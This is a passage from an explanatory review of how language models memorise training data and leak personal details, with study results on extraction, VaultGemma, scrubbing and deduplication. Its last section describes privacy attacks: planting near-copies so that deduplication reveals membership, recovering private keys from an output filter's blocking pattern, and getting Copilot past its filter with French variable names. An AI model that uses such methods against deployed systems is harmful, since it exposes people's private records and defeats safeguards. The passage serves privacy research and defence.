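2. Calculate the model's probability of completing each one, using the same method for both groups.
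3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, and set a threshold that only that share of the unseen passages exceeds.
4. Count a training passage as memorised only if its probability is above the threshold.

They first compared OLMo 2 32B's exact completions of Wikipedia passages from its training data with its exact completions of unseen passages. The training passages came from entries dated 2021 to 2023, and the unseen ones from entries dated 2024, after the training cutoff.

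| Length of the continuation | Training passages completed | False-positive level set by unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorisation in the 10-token test could be due to ordinary predictability. The 50-token test had almost no such problem, and its one apparent false positive was in the training data.

The longer test also detected more memorisation when the researchers used probabilities instead of a single greedy attempt. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of training passages above the threshold exceeded that rate by 2.6 percentage points with 50 tokens and by 1.1 points with 10. A short test can thus show more extraction but provide less evidence of memorisation.

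The two groups of Wikipedia entries still differ in date, a flaw that also undermined several membership tests. The date difference could explain part of the gap in the 10-token test, but it is unlikely to explain exact matches of 50 tokens in a row.

Cooper and colleagues tested single books by comparing each with a later book by the same author that the model had not seen. They compared *The Hunger Games*, for instance, with its 2025 prequel, after removing the prequel's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe. The threshold for memorisation was the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any 50-token continuation in the later book. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

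The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage at 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable within 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text that passes the comparison and can also be generated in a realistic number of attempts.

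Text that is memorised but not extractable can still be unsafe. An attacker who has narrowed Elena's diagnosis down to five possibilities may be able to identify it by checking which one the model assigns the highest probability, without getting the model to write her letter. Exposure measures how highly a model ranks the true text among such alternatives.

### Capacity in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store in total. They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorising them.

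Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂(2,048) = 11 bits, so a string carries 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits someone would still need to reconstruct the strings using the model. They subtracted this from the total number of bits in the strings to find how much the model had stored. As they added more strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings.

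Across the models, capacity averaged about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters, from 16 bits to 32, raised it only from 3.5 to 3.8. The estimate is a lower bound, since a model trained with a better method might store more.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be

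8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

Divided evenly over the training data, that capacity is about 0.002 bits per token, far too little to store anything. But a model does not divide its capacity evenly, and can use almost none of it on most pages and a great deal on a few.

If storing a passage exactly takes 3 bits per token, on top of what the model has learned about language in general, a novel of 110,000 tokens would need 330,000 bits, about one hundred-thousandth of the model's capacity. At that rate, the whole capacity would hold 9.6 billion tokens, or 0.06% of the training data. A model that stores only this tiny fraction of its training data could still contain thousands of complete books, or millions of private letters.

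One estimate is that a 6-billion-parameter model memorised at least 1% of the Pile, which is about 8 gigabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store only 2.7 gigabytes. The two figures are compatible because text compresses well and a passage that appears a hundred times in the data needs to be stored only once.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter does not hold for every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach on another family of small models trained to memorise random labels, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to a model with 8 billion is a large extrapolation. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, a model of that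 size could hold many documents.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text after carefully removing duplicates. As the amount of text grew, the share of training passages they could extract fell until it matched the share of unseen passages that the models completed. They concluded that extraction from large, deduplicated datasets reflects good prediction, not memory. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies of the supposedly unseen text may have been in the training data, and that failure with one extraction method is weak evidence about other methods. Both results can be right for their own data, because the web text had no repeated passages, whereas copies and quotations of a bestseller appear in many places.

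Researchers also disagree about what "stored" means. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that text which comes out of a model must be encoded in its parameters, because it could not be anywhere else. Google's researchers accept that models memorise, but deny that a model contains a copy of its training data. They describe a model as statistically able to generate some of that data under certain conditions. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone whose letter the model can reproduce.

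### Why models memorise at all

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argued that a model may have to memorise rare examples to be as accurate as possible. He defined an example's label as memorised if the model predicts it after training on that example but probably would not have done so otherwise.

If a hospital has 10,000 patient records and there are 1,000 rare conditions, each affecting one patient in 10,000, about 368 of the conditions will by chance appear exactly once in the records. Together, those 368 will account for about 3.7% of future patients. A model that ignores every one-off record will misdiagnose most of those patients, while one that memorises the records has a chance of recognising the next case.

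The model can't save space by memorising only the useful records, because it can't tell which those are. A condition that appears once may return next year or never. A correct record of a rare disease also looks much like a mislabelled record of a common one, and training rewards the model for fitting both.

The argument assumes that the data has a "long tail", meaning many rare groups that together make up a substantial share of cases. It also assumes that future cases come from the same mixture and that the common groups reveal little about the rare ones. If the rare diseases in the example were mild variants of common ones, the model could recognise them without memorising anyone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how well such theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

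Feldman's result also concerns labels. It explains why a model might need to memorise that an unusual set of symptoms meant psittacosis, but not why it would memorise the patient's phone number, which doesn't help diagnose other patients.

An experiment by Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, suggests why language models memorise some details. They fine-tuned models on files about invented job applicants, each with a portal number calculated from details in the file. When the rule was simple, the models learned it and memorised almost nothing. When the rule was too hard for them to learn, they could reduce their loss only by linking each number to the applicant's name, and they memorised the numbers. A real phone number follows no rule that a model could learn from the rest of the text. Because training penalises errors on every token, it pushes the model to store the number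 even though the number has no other use.

Stopping training when the loss on new data was lowest removed much of this memorisation. It helped least with rare details inside otherwise predictable text, because such details, like a patient's name in a standard letter, barely affect the average loss.

### Removing duplicates

Web data contain a lot of repetition. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, the collection of web pages used in the LiRA experiments on language models. After they removed exact and near duplicates, models trained on the remaining text produced memorised passages ten times less often. The models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better.

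Removing duplicates from training data has a large benefit because memorisation rises faster than the number of copies. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes research in which models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Deleting nine of ten copies should therefore reduce the risk far more than tenfold.

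Deduplication works less well on the most widely copied text. In their 2022 prefix tests, Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on C4 before and after the removal of repeated 50-token strings. The extractable share fell from 3.6% to 1.2% among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, but deduplication did not help for passages with more than about 100 copies. The researchers suspect that slightly altered copies remained after deduplication, and a passage with hundreds of copies is likely to have many of those.

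Deduplication also cannot help with a secret that appears only once, or a fact that many documents state in different words. It is still the obvious first step for any developer because it takes so few resources.

### VaultGemma and its price

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma. With one billion parameters, it was then the largest open model trained entirely with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. By the limit given earlier, no membership attack on a single sequence can find more than about 0.74% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

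Google used about 518,000 sequences in each of 100,000 training steps to keep the added noise from overwhelming what the model learned. It then ran a prefix test on roughly a million training passages and found no exact or approximate memorisation, whereas all the other Gemma models showed some.

The privacy made the model considerably less accurate. These are some of its scores, in per cent, beside those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and the largest GPT-2 from 2019:

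| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |

VaultGemma's loss in performance was greatest in general knowledge, as expected from a method that limits what a model can learn from any one text. Sinha and McKenna (2025), who announced the model for Google, judged it about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Part of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2's data and design.

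Sinha and McKenna also explained that, under the guarantee, VaultGemma essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can learn a fact that appears in many. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For seven copies of a sequence, the ε values could add up to 14, which allows a factor of more than a million.

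*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) confirms this gap with an outside test on about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. Five attempts per passage raised VaultGemma's figure to 9.8%.

Diwan and colleagues did not confirm that the passages were in Google's training data, and they had no matched unseen text for comparison, so some completions may have been good guesses. But in one case VaultGemma supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that no model could plausibly guess. These completions are consistent with Google's result, because Google sampled its data evenly and mostly tested passages with few copies, whereas Diwan and colleagues tested passages for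 which the guarantee is weakest.

A privately trained model may also fill the gaps in its knowledge with falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that VaultGemma's statements were less factual than those of ordinary Gemma models. They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles and asked it to write about topics from them. For recent AI topics, which GPT-J could not have known about beforehand, they measured the share of its claims that the original article supported:

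| Training | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuning at ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuning at ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, the model was no better than if it had never been trained on the articles. The differences were small, and the one between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 was not statistically significant on these topics. However, human reviewers found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. In a further experiment, Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it.

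Ustaomeroglu and colleagues likewise found that differential privacy removed most of the gain from fine-tuning on student essays and clinical cases. They instead trained a reference model on half of the records and the released model on the other half, penalising the released model whenever it assigned a token a much higher probability than the reference did. This brought memorisation close to the level of a model that had never seen the records, with little loss of accuracy. The method doesn't provide the formal limit that differential privacy does, but it may be the better choice for a hospital that can't accept the loss of accuracy from differential privacy.

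## How much models memorise about named people and patients

Some of the text that researchers extracted from GPT-2 and ChatGPT contained real contact details. It is harder to show that a model has memorised personal details than a page of a novel, because many personal details are easy to guess.

Suppose Elena Marsh works for Oakfield Council, and a model completes the words "Elena Marsh, Oakfield Council, email:" with elena.marsh@oakfield.org. The model may have memorised the address from a web page, or it may have guessed the address by combining her name and her employer's in the usual format for work addresses, as a stranger could. Such a guess does not count as a leak here.

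### Cues in the prompt

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many tests of leakage mistake guesses for memory. They call the hints in a prompt cues, and measure them by how much of the personal detail the prompt already contains:

overlap = longest run of characters that the prompt and the detail share / length of the detail

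The comparison ignores capitalisation, spaces and punctuation. For an e-mail address, the researchers leave out endings such as ".org", calculate the overlap separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, and average the two results, weighted by the length of each part.

| Prompt | Correct address | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Elena Marsh, Oakfield Council, email: | elena.marsh@oakfield.org | (10 + 8) / 18 = 1.00 |
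| The email of Elena Marsh is | elena.marsh@oakfield.org | (10 + 2) / 18 = 0.67 |
| The email of Elena Marsh is | kestrel71@oakfield.org | (2 + 2) / 17 = 0.24 |

The 2s come from the letters "el", which happen to occur in both strings. In the last row, nothing in the prompt suggests "kestrel71", so a correct answer would be strong evidence that the model had memorised the address.

Luo and colleagues tested mGPT, a family of open multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters. The training data, a collection of web pages called mC4, are public, so the researchers could look up which details were in them. They took about 49,000 passages in 32 languages, each containing a name, an e-mail address and a phone number. In one test, they gave the model the 100 tokens that came before a detail in the training data and checked whether greedy decoding produced the detail. These are the results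 for the largest model:

| | E-mail addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| Average overlap when correct | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average overlap when wrong | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Among prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the share of correct addresses was close to zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers came from prompts that already gave most of the digits, for instance because a page listed a phone number and a nearly identical fax number. If the prompt contains 020 7946 0158 and the answer is 020 7946 0159, the prompt already gives ten of the eleven digits, an overlap of 0.91.

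In another test, the prompt gave the person's name, and sometimes one other detail, but not the original text. The largest model produced the right e-mail address in only 0.06% of attempts. About four in five of these were Gmail addresses, typically just the person's name in a common format. The model also produced 12 correct phone numbers, all in Russian, and in each case the prompt included an e-mail address containing the number.

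The best evidence that the model was guessing comes from about 16,800 further passages whose addresses were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the model completed these addresses about as often as those in its training data.

The models may still have memorised some personal data. Luo and colleagues list a Belarusian e-mail address that the largest model completed with an overlap of zero, and an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20. The model is unlikely to have guessed either from the prompt. The method also excludes every address that was easy to guess, even if the model had also memorised it. When the researchers asked the largest model to list phone numbers, it produced 2,074 real ones. They consider this negligible because the true-positive rate was 0.28%. That rate implies that the model generated roughly 740,000 numbers. Some would be real by chance, and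 without a comparison with random numbers it is hard to tell how many the model had memorised. An attacker would also find it hard to tell which numbers were real.

Luo and colleagues studied only what models memorise in pre-training. A hospital or law firm is more likely to fine-tune an existing model on its own files, and other researchers have found much higher rates of memorisation in fine-tuning.

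### Models fine-tuned on court cases, e-mails and reviews

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, the Enron e-mails and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers. They then tried three attacks, all of which needed the model's token probabilities or samples drawn from them:

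- In extraction, the attacker generates about four million tokens without a prompt and collects the personal details in them.
- In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence from the training data with a name blanked out and tries to restore it.
- In inference, the attacker also has a list of 100 candidates that includes the right one, so random guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

The version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters gave these results:

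| Fine-tuning data | Personal details extracted | Names reconstructed | Right candidate chosen from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 23.0% | 18.3% | 70.1% |
| Enron e-mails | 7.2% | 12.7% | 50.5% |
| Healthcare reviews | 13.6% | 1.7% | 28.3% |

The researchers partly addressed the objection about cues by excluding details that GPT-2 had already produced or guessed correctly before fine-tuning, such as famous names and names that were obvious from the rest of the sentence. This control is useful but incomplete, because fine-tuning also teaches a model which kinds of names tend to appear in which kinds of judgment. A comparison with judgments left out of the fine-tuning data would have shown how much of the 70% came from such patterns.

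The objection applies less to extraction, since there was no prompt to provide cues. How often a detail was generated rose in proportion to how often it appeared in the training data, and some details that appeared only once were also generated. But only 30% of the details the court model generated were in its training data, so an attacker who believed all of them would be wrong about most.

The harm also differs between the attacks. Extraction may reveal a name but not what the person did or suffered, which matters mainly if being in the dataset is itself sensitive. Reconstruction and inference link the name to a sentence, which may be about a crime or an illness. The healthcare reviews are a poor proxy for medical records, because they are public posts about dentists, psychologists and other providers, and many of the names in them probably belong to staff.

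### Contact details and other people's data

Contact details seem to be unusually easy to memorise. In *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting*, Leybzon (2024) gave OLMo 7B, an open model, the first 32 tokens of about 1.2 million documents from its training data. The model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly for 2.19% of them. Leybzon then used another language model to sort the memorised passages, and a random sample of the same size, by type of content.

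| Type of passage | Share of random sample | Share of memorised passages | Implied rate of memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details | 0.48% | 1.59% | about 7% |
| Text about named individuals, except news | 10.59% | 2.58% | about 0.5% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Contact details are 3.3 times as common among the memorised passages as in the sample (1.59/0.48), so the model must have memorised them at about 3.3 times the average rate of 2.19%. It memorised ordinary prose about people at about a quarter of the average rate.

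The labels are imperfect, and the contact details include those of businesses. Leybzon also noticed that many passages that stayed memorised for most of training followed a template, especially those with contact details. The cue objection could still apply to these, since a template makes much of a passage predictable. But a model would rarely get 32 tokens in a row right if they included an unfamiliar phone number.

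Whether a model reveals one person's e-mail address can also depend on which other people's addresses are in the training data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted e-mail addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short pieces of unrelated web text and counted how many of the inserted addresses it produced.

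The model output 57 addresses when trained on half of them and 283 when trained on all of them. Adding addresses also made the model output more of the earlier ones. In the most extreme case, it output about 7.5 times as many of the original tenth of the addresses after the researchers added the other nine-tenths. These figures are for random sampling of tokens, and the effect was weaker with greedy decoding.

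The model produced some email addresses only after further training on other text, which Borkar and colleagues call assisted memorisation. The main cause seems to be names that several addresses share. The researchers identified 177 such addresses, removed text containing the same names from the later training data, and trained the model again. It then produced only 10 of the addresses. A model may therefore produce an address like john.mccarthy@gmail.com because it has since seen other people called John or McCarthy.

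Removing data can have a similar effect. The researchers deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data and repeated the same prompts, which produced new addresses. They had to do this several times before the prompts produced no more. Retraining on the full data also changed which addresses came out, but removal exposed more new addresses than retraining did in all five trials. The first model could already predict most of the newly exposed addresses easily.

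Part of the increase from adding addresses may be lucky guessing, because a model trained on more Enron addresses has more names to combine and can learn the format better. Those cues came from the fine-tuning data, since the prompts contained no useful ones. Even so, a developer who deletes one person's details and retrains should also test whether the new model leaks everyone else's.

### Hospital notes and health records

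Leaking a diagnosis tied to a name is far more serious than leaking an e-mail address, which is usually just a nuisance. The few studies of leaked diagnoses have had mixed results.

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested a BERT model trained on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. Simple probes could not meaningfully recover sensitive information from it. The result is reassuring about easy attacks on that kind of model, but it can't be extended to chatbots, because BERT learns to fill in missing words and companies mostly use such models to classify text, whereas GPT-style models generate it.

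Researchers who tested for membership rather than recall found small leaks. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients' records. They tested it on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from its test data. The loss attack identified 1.46% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, with an AUC of 0.539. If one pair in ten were a member, a positive result would be correct about 14% of the time, hardly better than the 10% expected by chance.

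Rewording the pairs made almost no difference. An attacker who knows roughly what a record contains may therefore do as well as one who has the exact text, although both do badly on this model. Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier work that found leakage of up to 7% from models trained on clinical notes. Small models and models that fill in missing words leaked less. None of these figures means that a model reproduced a patient's notes. They are also averages, which can hide a few very exposed patients, as in the audit by Knolle and colleagues.

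Some newer models are trained on sequences of medical codes for diagnoses, tests and treatments, with no free text. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* proposes tests for these models that need only prompts and outputs, including some meant to distinguish memory of a patient from general medical knowledge. Suppose a model adds a code for HIV to Elena's history after the code for her pneumonia. If it does the same for most patients with that kind of pneumonia, it has applied a medical pattern. If it adds the code only after her exact history, and not after trivially different ones, it has probably memorised her record. A correct guess based on a medical pattern could hurt her just as much, but removing her record from the training data would not prevent it.

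The most direct test of memorised diagnoses used invented identifiers. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues assigned a code such as ZYRA-4927 to each patient in a set of published clinical cases, then fine-tuned models to give the diagnosis when shown the code and the case description. They then tested the models with the code alone. The code is unrelated to the illness, so the prompt contains no cue of the kind that Luo and colleagues object to.

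When the training data contained only 20 cases, models with 410 million parameters or more gave higher probabilities to the correct diagnoses of those patients than to those of unseen patients, with an average AUC of about 0.9. This was measured at the point where their loss on new cases was lowest. With 2,000 cases, all but the largest models memorised much less. Part of the effect may have been a general preference for diagnoses in the training data, whatever the code, and 20 patients is a very small sample. But a hospital department that fine-tunes a model on a few dozen unusual cases would be using a similarly small training set.

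### Scrubbing identifiers

The obvious remedy is scrubbing, which means removing names and other identifiers before training. A program called a tagger marks the personal details and replaces each one with a blank. Lukas and colleagues compared scrubbing with differential privacy on the court judgments. They measured how much each method degraded the model by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on new text. Lower perplexity is better.

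| | No defence | Scrubbing | Differential privacy (ε = 8) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Details extracted | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Right candidate chosen from 100 | 70% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AUC of membership inference | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing stopped the recovery of names, but it was still easy to detect whether a judgment had been used in training, because the rest of its text remained in the training data. Much of the increase in perplexity from scrubbing is unavoidable in a model that isn't supposed to produce names. Blanking out the personal details that the undefended model generated alone raised its perplexity from 9 to 14.

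The zeros in the table understate the leakage. The researchers used the same tagger to remove the details and to look for leaks, so any detail it failed to remove was likely to be missed in the count too. They cite a tagger for clinical text that found 97% of names but only 80% of care-unit numbers. If a hospital's letters mention patients' names 100,000 times, a 97% success rate leaves 3,000 mentions in the training data. Taggers also miss descriptions that identify someone without naming them, such as details of their appearance.

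A model trained on the Enron e-mails with differential privacy never produced a real phone number, but it still produced real e-mail addresses. E-mail addresses tend to follow from a person's name, so some of these were probably correct guesses, which differential privacy does not protect against.

### Replacing repeated addresses

A milder form of scrubbing keeps a detail the first time it appears and disguises the repeats. In *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, Joshi and Smith (2025) tried this on 10,000 Enron e-mails, which contained 24,480 different addresses. The most common one appeared 879 times. Each time an address reappears, their program keeps the first name, the last name or the domain, chosen at random, and replaces the other two. It might turn kay.mann@enron.com into bob.mann@yahoo.org in one e-mail and into a different address in the next.

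The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the altered e-mails and prompted it with 16,000 pieces of web text. Averaged over the training run, the results were:

| Training data | Share of addresses extracted | Perplexity on new Enron e-mails |
|---|---|---|
| Original e-mails | 0.308% | 6.43 |
| Repeated addresses replaced | 0.049% | 6.80 |
| Headers with repeated addresses deleted | 0.084% | 7.96 |

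Joshi and Smith report that extraction fell by about 81% on average, while perplexity rose by 5.7%. The number of extracted addresses fell from about 75 to about 12. The reduction was nearly the same in a second model, GPT-Neo. Deleting the headers protected fewer addresses and reduced accuracy more on Enron e-mails, but it gave the better balance of privacy and accuracy on unrelated web text.

The method does not protect an address that appears only once, as many in the collection do. It also fills the training data with false addresses, some of which may belong to real people. The false addresses are built from the names of other people in the e-mails, and Borkar and colleagues found that this kind of overlap could make a model reveal addresses from earlier in its training. Far fewer addresses were extracted overall, but a few people may have ended up more exposed than before. Applying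 the method to diagnoses would be unwise, because a model trained on randomly substituted illnesses would learn false medical information.

### Penalising what only one record supports

Scrubbing and replacement both depend on finding the personal details first, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' TRAP penalty, which is based on a reference model, does not.

One test used 2,000 files with 20 random four-digit numbers hidden among them, each belonging to one invented job applicant. For a model fine-tuned with LoRA alone, the most successful of four scores had an AUC of about 0.76 on these numbers. Adding the penalty reduced this to 0.57, almost the level of a model that had never seen the files, and increased the loss on new files by only about a thousandth. On the clinical cases, the penalty removed about half of the leakage from Llama 3.1 8B and raised its loss of 1.62 by at most 0.1.

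The penalty adds up to a third to the computation in each training run, on top of training the reference model, and the released model learns from only half of the records. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues have not tested it against an attacker who trains imitation models to get round the defence. They also found that models memorised less when they had more records to learn from and when each training step made smaller changes to the parameters. A hospital can choose the smallest step size that still gives good results before it tries anything more elaborate.

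### Rates that measure different things

The rates in these studies range from zero to 70%, mostly because the researchers gave their attackers different information and counted different outcomes as successes. Choosing a name from 100 candidates is much easier than getting a model to produce an address in response to unrelated text. Some rates are shares of all the personal details in a dataset, while others are shares of attempts or of members, and only some studies tried to rule out guesses. None of these rates is the chance that a chatbot would reveal a particular patient's illness to a stranger.

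| Study | Model and data | What the attacker has | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT 13B, web pages | The 100 tokens before an address | Address completed exactly | 1.08%, near zero with few cues |
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT 13B, web pages | A name, sometimes with a phone number | Address completed exactly | 0.06% |
| Lukas and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, court judgments | Samples generated without a prompt | Share of all personal details that came out | 23% |
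| Lukas and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, court judgments | A sentence with a blank and 100 candidates | Right candidate chosen | 70% |
| Leybzon | OLMo 7B, web pages and other text | The first 32 tokens of a document | Next 32 tokens exact, for contact details | About 7% |
| Borkar and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, Wikipedia text with Enron addresses | 25,000 unrelated prompts | Number of addresses that came out | 283 |
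| Joshi and Smith | GPT-2 XL, Enron e-mails | 16,000 unrelated prompts | Share of all addresses that came out | 0.31%, or 0.05% with repeats replaced |
| Lehman and colleagues | BERT, hospital records | Simple probes | Meaningful recovery of sensitive information | None |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Llemr, hospital records | A question, its answer and token probabilities | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 1.46% |
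| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Models of 410 million parameters or more, 20 clinical cases | A patient code and the diagnosis to test | AUC | About 0.9 |

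## Leaks through filters, retrieval databases and shared training

Most of the rates above describe a model tested by itself. A deployed system also has programs that clean the training data, check the answers or fetch documents, and these can reveal records that nobody could recover from the model alone. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) call such leaks side channels. In two of their main examples, the leak comes from a step added to protect privacy.

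### Removing duplicates before private training

Removing duplicates reduces memorisation, but it also means that one record can affect whether another is kept. Suppose a hospital's clean-up program deletes every copy of any record that appears more than once, ignoring the outcome when it compares records. Someone who can add to the data submits a copy of Elena Marsh's record with a false outcome. If her real record is there, the program deletes both; otherwise, the model learns from the false copy. So if the model shows no trace of the false outcome, Elena's record was probably in the data.

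The false copy is much easier to detect than the real record, because nothing else in the data would lead a model to predict that outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues tested the idea on small photographs in ten categories, and measured the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%:

| Treatment of duplicates | Attack | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| None | LiRA | 2.6% |
| None | Best attack with planted copies | 6.3% |
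| Delete every copy | Side channel, one planted copy | 98.0% |
| Keep one of several exact copies | Side channel, one planted copy | 40.9% |
| Keep one of several near-copies | Side channel, eight planted near-copies | 90.4% |

The attack is weaker if the program keeps one of the exact copies, because the planted copy then survives about half the time even when the target is in the data. The attacker can restore most of the attack's strength by planting near-copies that resemble the target but not one another, so that the program removes most of them only if the target is present.

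Differential privacy ought to limit any such attack. The training method did provide its guarantee, but only for the data left after the clean-up. In one test, the researchers planted 256 near-copies of a photograph. Two collections that differed only in that photograph before the clean-up differed in 256 photographs after it, and a guarantee for one record is much weaker for 256. From the success of their attack, the researchers calculated a lower bound on the ε of the whole system:

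| ε calculated for the training alone | ε of the whole system |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | At least 17 |
| 3 | At least 22 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the largest share of members an attack can find rises from about 0.27% at ε = 1 to 100% at ε = 7.5.

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because the risk from leaving them in is greater. Their attack requires a close copy of the target record and a way to add data to the training set, which is realistic for web pages but much less so for a hospital's own records. A hospital could also remove duplicates only within each patient's file and calculate the privacy guarantee per patient. One patient's presence would then not affect which of another patient's records the program keeps.

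### Filters that block memorised text

A company can compare each output with the training data and block exact matches. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offers a similar option for public code. A strict filter guarantees that the system never outputs a long passage from its training data word for word, but that guarantee also lets users infer what the data contains. Any long passage the system outputs cannot be in the training data. If the system fails to output a passage even when the prompt makes it by far the most likely answer, the filter has probably blocked it, so the passage is probably in the data.

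In the earlier example of Elena's five possible diagnoses, an attacker could look for the one version of her letter that the system can't write.

To find out how much a filter could reveal, the researchers added one to GPT-Neo that blocked any 20-token sequence from its training data. They then added 1,000 private keys, which people use to log in to servers, to the filter's list of blocked text, but never trained the model on them. They recovered about 90% of the keys from the pattern of blocked outputs, knowing only the standard line that opens every such key.

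The model had memorised none of the keys, so training it with differential privacy would have made no difference. The filter needs the exact text to block it, and adding one record to its list can change an answer completely.

Each key took an average of about 340,000 queries, which a service could notice or limit. Choosing among five diagnoses should take far fewer queries. The researchers used the filter on Copilot itself only to estimate when GitHub had last collected training data, by testing code from successive versions of a popular project. Copilot could produce all the code added after October 2021 with the filter on, so that was probably the cutoff.

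A filter can't safely protect private text from people who can query the system freely. A company could put only public text on the filter's list, so that a blocked answer reveals no secrets. It would then have to protect private text in some other way, preferably by keeping it out of the training data.

Exact-match filters also miss copies with small changes. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that Copilot's filter blocked a famous piece of code from a video game, but that Copilot produced it when the prompt used French variable names. Even without a special prompt, Copilot sometimes continued widely copied text with a few changes in capitals, spacing or spelling, and the result passed the filter.

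The researchers saw the same behaviour in GPT-Neo using their own filter. When the filter blocked the next word of a memorised passage, the model sometimes produced a close substitute, such as "&" for "and", and then continued the passage. A reader would regard the result as a copy. A letter about Elena with one comma changed would still reveal what it said about her.

Measured memorisation as much as doubled when near-copies were counted as well as exact ones. Ippolito and colleagues caution that their test for near-copies may count too many passages or too few. A filter with looser matching would catch more altered copies but also block more text that was not copied, and users could still learn something from what it blocked.

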